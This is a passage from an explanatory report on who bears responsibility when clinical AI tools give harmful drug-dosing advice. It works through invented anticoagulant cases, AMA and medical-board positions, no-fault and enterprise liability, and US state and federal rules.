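Sokol's advice, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports it, is that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it, and should record those grounds. "AI consulted, clinical judgement applied" does not meet that test, because a doctor could write it after any decision. A useful note for the invented patient takes only a few lines:

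> I asthe literature tool about the apixaban dose. Its answer was 5 mg twice daily, based on her recorded weight of 64 kg. Today she weighs 58 kg and her creatinine is 2.3. She meets two of the three label criteria for the lower dose, so I prescribed 2.5 mg twice daily. Her creatinine clearance is about 20, below the limit in the main trial. We discussed warfarin and taking no anticoagulant. She fears a stroke more than a bleed and accepts the uncertainty. I will recheck her kidney function in four weeks.

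The note records what the tool advised, which facts it used, what the doctor checked, and why she chose a different dose. It also records the patient's wishes, which a query log would not show. If the doctor had accepted the tool's advice, she would have needed to explain why just as clearly.

Clinicians shouldn't have to copy out technical details. Xu proposes a secure audit trail that would record the model version, the sources it retrieved, the question and answer, and how the clinician responded. This would matter for a tool whose answers change between sessions, since the same question might produce a different dose a year later. The log could also protect a doctor. In the first Penda study, such a log might have shown whether the clinician saw the red alerts about the infant who died.

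Detailed logs could make defensive medicine worse if employers or lawyers treated every rejected recommendation as suspicious. A log might show that a doctor closed a source after four seconds, but not that she had read the same trial the week before. None of the mock-jury experiments tested whether a written explanation reduces blame. The double-reading result suggests it might, since participants were more lenient when they knew the radiologist had formed his own view. Doctors shouldn't rely on this effect, but a note written before anyone knows the outcome is much more credible than an explanation given after the patient has been harmed.

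## Proposals for dividing responsibility among doctors, hospitals and developers

Proposals to share responsibility more widely mostly concern cases where a doctor makes the decision but someone else controls the information behind it. For example, a good clinical note records what the doctor knew, but she can't write down a fact that the software used and never showed her.

### An outdated kidney result

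Suppose the invented 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation goes to a hospital that requires doctors to use a dosing tool whenever they start an anticoagulant. The tool recommends 150 mg twice daily of dabigatran, a drug that leaves the body mostly through the kidneys. It used a 14-month-old creatinine result of 1.2 from a regional database that the doctor can't open. The screen shows only "adjusted for kidney function", without the value or its date.

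Her creatinine is now 2.3, and her clearance has fallen from about 43 mL/min to 22. The US label halves the dose to 75 mg when clearance is between 15 and 30. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and three weeks later the patient has a serious bleed.

The doctor could have prevented this by ordering a blood test. The drug's label tells prescribers to assess kidney function before starting it. But her employer told her to use the tool, and the screen gave her reason to think the tool had already done the assessment.

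### What the American Medical Association wants

Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, is concerned about a similar case. An AI system could make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, the AMA warns, and the physician might be unable to verify the inputs.

On 29 October 2026 the AMA released a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the issue brief as arguing that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates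 adopted a policy of seeking new laws, as reported in NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy commits the AMA to lobbying but doesn't itself change any law.

| What the AMA wants | Position now | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for physicians who use an AI product as intended | Following AI advice is no defence if care fell below the standard | The patient would have to claim against someone else |
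| Protection for physicians who decline to use AI or follow its advice | Rejected advice can count as evidence against the doctor | The rejection could not make her liable |
| Liability for vendors, manufacturers or distributors of defective products | Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and developers point to the doctor's final decision | A patient harmed by a defect would have a clearer claim against the company |
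| Compulsory liability insurance for AI companies | Mostly a matter for the company and its contracts | Money would be available even if the company failed |
| Disclosure of limitations and performance data | FDA recommends this for exempt decision support software | Disclosure would become a legal duty |
| Responsibility for organisations that require a particular product | A hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence, but less often for that of independent doctors | It would also answer for harmful errors that follow from its requirement |

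The first protection depends on the tool's intended use, which the developer usually defines. If the developer instructs doctors to verify every recommendation, the doctor in the dabigatran case did not use the tool as intended and gets no protection. If it instructs them only to enter the order and read the result, even a doctor who accepted an absurd dose could claim protection. A legislature could avoid both problems by protecting doctors who made the checks practical with the information they had. But that is close to the ordinary standard of care, so the new law would add little.

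Read literally, the two protections for doctors would also leave some patients worse off than they are today. Suppose the patient weighs 58 kg and her doctor prescribes 5 mg of apixaban, double the label dose. The doctor could claim protection whether the tool recommended 5 mg and she followed it, or recommended 2.5 mg and she rejected it, while a colleague who made the same mistake without AI would be liable. A narrower rule, that rejecting AI advice is not in itself evidence of negligence, would be better. It would address the mock jurors' harshness towards doctors who rejected standard advice, but would not excuse the overdose.

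The provision on required tools fits the dabigatran case well, but lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a requirement. A hospital might leave doctors formally free to ignore a tool, then build it into every order screen and schedule appointments on the assumption that they use it. I would count that as a requirement, because the hospital has removed most of the choice.

Insurance matters because a patient cannot collect damages from a company that has no money. Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the doctor, 40 per cent to the hospital and 50 per cent to the developer, which has gone bankrupt without insurance. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient receives $500,000. Where the law makes defendants jointly liable for the full $1 million, she can collect it all from the hospital, which then bears the developer's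 share.

Bruce notes that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. A hospital that signs one in the developer's favour may have to pay for the developer's defect, whatever share of responsibility the jury assigned. The patient still gets her money, but the developer loses a financial reason to fix the screen.

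Some of these ideas predate the current tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage* describes an earlier AMA report that called for clearly aligned liability and incentives where AI use is mandatory. HIT Consultant reports that in late 2023 the AMA wanted to limit physicians' liability but keep to existing legal approaches. It now wants legislators to change the law.

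### One doctor who must answer

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. In guidance adopted in April 2024, it held doctors ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. It expects them to be able to explain why they did or didn't follow an AI recommendation.

Holding the doctor responsible gives the patient one person who owes her an explanation. The patient who bled has never met the developer and may not know that the tool exists. If the doctor, hospital and developer share responsibility, each can blame the other two, and she may spend years finding out which of them controlled the kidney result. The doctor is also the last person who can stop the order, and the only one of the three who has spoken to the patient. If doctors could blame the software, some would check less.

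Medical boards also need a rule they can apply. They have power over doctors' licences but generally none over software companies, so a board that accepted "the tool recommended it" as an explanation would have nobody else to question.

Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that he was surprised by how much the guidance emphasised physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly, and that developers should bear some too, though he acknowledged obstacles to suing them.

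The AMA and the boards disagree less than they appear to, because the boards deal with accountability and the AMA's proposed laws deal mostly with liability. A doctor may have to give the patient an explanation and tell the board why she ordered no blood test, while the hospital and developer pay the compensation. The two positions conflict when a board disciplines a doctor for an error she had no practical way to detect. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) reports that on 12 November, three days after the AMA adopted its policy, the two organisations released proceedings from a joint forum on oversight, liability and training.

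### Blame that follows control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls what worries the AMA a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame a human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had limited control over it. The operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems.

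The crumple zone concept fits the dabigatran case because the doctor could not see the input. It fits the apixaban overdose much less well, since a doctor could have quickly caught that mistake by weighing the patient and checking the drug label.

*Calibrating AI Reliance*, a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum by Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers, applies a related argument to physicians. Hospitals and the public expect physicians to know when to trust an AI system and when to override it, but physicians often lack the information to tell. They risk blame for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice. Patil and her co-authors call this expectation superhuman and want organisations to support physicians with checklists, training and feedback on past decisions. The article is an opinion piece without new data, but the CORA physicians made both kinds of error, even with sources on the screen.

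Assigning blame according to control also makes economic sense, because some people can prevent an error with far less work than others. Suppose doctors at the hospital use the tool to start 2,000 patients a year on anticoagulants, and one recommendation in 50 uses an outdated kidney result. Spending three minutes verifying each result would take doctors 100 hours a year. If they forget one check in ten, about four patients a year would still get a recommendation based on old data (2,000 × 0.02 × 0.1). The developer could fix the problem in every hospital that uses the tool with perhaps a week of work, by displaying the date of the result or blocking recommendations based on results older than three months.

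Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA's October framework for AI that carries out clinical tasks ties accountability to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding. By those criteria, most of the responsibility for the bleed belongs to the developer that hid the date and the hospital that required the tool without noticing that the date was hidden. Some remains with the doctor, because she had the authority to order a blood test first.

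The criteria also count against any broad protection for doctors. In June the AMA adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI cannot replace physician judgement (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). Doctors who insist on the final say can't also disclaim responsibility for most of its consequences. A speaker named Curtis accepted this, telling physicians that they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes. In return, he wanted the law to make developers disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do (Medical Economics, *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*).

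It is fair to blame a doctor for failing to oversee an AI system only if the doctor was able to oversee it. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), written for an AMA meeting, argues that a "human in the loop" supervises effectively only with enough time, information and authority to override the system, and that many workplaces do not consistently provide these. The doctor in the dabigatran case had the authority to override the system but lacked the information.

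### Hospitals, developers and patients

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because many systems are opaque, which makes flaws hard to find. That is reasonable for errors inside the model, but opacity is a poor reason to rely on developers to find a broken or outdated data connection, which the hospital's own staff can test and the developer may not be able to see.

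Developers have a good argument against having to pay for every bad outcome. They don't examine the patient, and they can't stop a hospital from connecting a tool to the wrong database or using it for patients it was not built for. Such broad liability might also lead them to withdraw useful products or charge small clinics more than those clinics could afford. This argument doesn't excuse a developer whose screen hides the age of a result. AdvaMed wants to limit new monitoring duties, but monitoring is one way a developer would learn that its tool was using old data.

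Patients are less organised than other parties in this debate, but Khullar and colleagues surveyed both the public and physicians in *Public vs Physician Views of Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). About 66 per cent of the public thought physicians should be liable for an error in AI-assisted care, compared with 57 per cent of physicians. Physicians were more likely than the public to want vendors to be liable (44 per cent compared with 33 per cent). The survey predates ChatGPT, and people may have named the doctor because they couldn't picture any other responsible party.

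An injured patient needs money for her care, an explanation, and some assurance that the same thing will not happen to someone else. The AMA describes clear accountability as a protection for patients. Its proposals could protect her if they gave her a defendant who could pay, but not if they only freed the doctor from liability.

### Hospital-wide liability and no-fault compensation

Under hospital-wide liability, which lawyers call enterprise liability, the hospital alone pays for negligent care on its premises, including care by doctors it does not employ. US reformers considered the idea in the early 1990s. Under no-fault compensation, a fund pays injured patients, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand has used this system for decades. A public body compensates people for injuries caused by treatment, patients give up the right to sue for compensatory damages,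 and a separate commissioner investigates complaints about care.

The dabigatran case comes out differently under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who would pay the patient | What she would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Current US negligence law | The doctor, the hospital or both, and possibly the developer | That each party she sues was careless and caused the bleed |
| Physician alone | The doctor, through her insurer | That a reasonable doctor would have ordered a blood test |
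| AMA policy | The hospital that required the tool, or the developer if hiding the date was a defect | That the tool's error caused the bleed |
| Hospital-wide liability | The hospital | That careless care caused the bleed, without having to show whose |
| No-fault compensation | The fund | That treatment caused an injury beyond its ordinary risks |

If the physician alone is liable, the patient has a simple claim, but she could easily lose it. She gets nothing if the jury decides that a reasonable doctor would have relied on the AI summary. If the jury decides the opposite, the doctor's insurer pays and the software stays the same.

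Hospital-wide liability does better here. The patient has one defendant that is likely to have money, and the hospital has a reason to demand a date on the screen before it renews the contract. The hospital could recover part of the cost from the developer unless it had signed an indemnification clause. The main drawbacks are that a hospital paying for every mistake may restrict doctors' freedom to depart from the tool, and that the scheme doesn't help patients of small independent practices, where a doctor can use a free literature tool and there is no hospital to hold liable.

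A no-fault fund would spare the patient a dispute about fault, but she would still have to prove that the overdose caused her bleed, which is difficult because people also bleed on the correct dose of dabigatran. A fund also weakens the incentive to prevent errors unless it charges more to companies and hospitals with worse records.

A levy on AI answers could pay for such a fund. Its size would depend on how often answers cause injuries that qualify for compensation, and until someone measures that rate, neither a legislature nor an insurer can set a sensible price. If one answer in a million caused such an injury, and the average payment was $500,000, the levy would be 50 cents per answer. OpenEvidence receives roughly 28 million questions a month, so it would owe about $168 million a year, more than a third of the low end of its expected advertising revenue. At one in ten million, the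 levy would be 5 cents per answer.

In this case, I would hold the hospital as a whole liable, let it recover money from the developer, and separately require the doctor to explain her decision. Ordinary negligence law already works reasonably well when a doctor chooses a tool herself and ignores a label she could have read.

### Rules already in force outside device law

No national policy or governance structure covers AI that falls outside the FDA's device rules, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026). KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) reports that hospitals, doctors and insurers are adopting AI without substantial federal intervention. States have filled some of the gap.

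In Texas, Senate Bill 1188 has since September 2025 allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they act within their licence and review the records that the AI creates. They must also tell patients that they use it. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the time treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. California's law, in force since January 2025, is narrower. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

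These laws would do little for the patient on dabigatran. In Texas, she would learn that her doctor had used AI. The doctor could comply by reviewing what the tool had written without ever seeing the date of the kidney result. An executive order of December 2025 directed the federal government to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order can't repeal them by itself.

Federal non-discrimination law applies more directly to decision tools. Under a 2024 rule that implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, hospitals and doctors who receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. Both duties took effect in May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's extension to gender identity but left the rest of the duty on decision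 tools in place.

The rule does not ban such inputs. The Cockcroft–Gault formula uses age and sex, and a hospital could justify using them because they improve the estimate of kidney function. The duty to identify such inputs is hardest to meet for a doctor in a small practice, who can rarely find out which variables a vendor's model uses. The rule addresses unfair treatment of groups, but an outdated result can harm patients in any group.

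The guidance that best fits the dabigatran case is voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published recommendations with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They advise hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, protect data, check tools for bias, train staff, monitor performance after deployment and report safety problems confidentially. A hospital that regularly tested the tool on its own patients would have had a fair chance of finding the outdated results. But the recommendations are not accreditation standards, so a hospital could ignore them without losing its accreditation.

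### Feeling relieved of responsibility

Doctors' own sense of responsibility affects how carefully they check, whatever the law provides. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. Eleven said that responsibility stays with the doctor and cannot pass to the AI. Seven raised the concern that AI support could make doctors feel less responsible or hand decisions over. Five of those seven were also among the eleven, so they evidently thought that doctors could know they were responsible and still feel it less.

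The trainees' working conditions help to explain this. Nine used AI to confirm a judgement they had already made, sometimes because no senior colleague was available. One said that in a hospital you call the senior physician. Confirmation from a chatbot may feel just as reassuring as a senior colleague's agreement, but only the colleague takes on some responsibility for the plan. One trainee thought responsibility could be shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal liability for its product's answers.

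The sample was small, and nearly all the trainees used AI at least weekly. The counts show how many people raised a theme and don't measure how common the feeling is among doctors. Nobody measured whether those who felt relieved checked less.

In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, Kharko, Locher and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,006 UK general practitioners in February 2024. Only 2 per cent thought that using generative AI would reduce their risk of legal action, while 34 per cent expected the risk to increase, 20 per cent expected no change and 44 per cent didn't know. (These figures follow the paper's breakdown by AI use; a sentence in its text swaps the 34 and the 20.) One respondent wrote, "Who will take the blame????" Doctors who had used AI in their practice were less uncertain, but only 6 per cent of them expected a lower risk.

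The two studies cover different countries, years and questions, so they can't show how often one doctor holds both views. Together they suggest that AI may make some doctors feel less responsible, while hardly any believe it reduces their legal risk. The AMA's policy would narrow that gap for tools that an employer requires. It would help the German trainees much less, because they mostly used free applications on their own devices, which no employer had told them to use.
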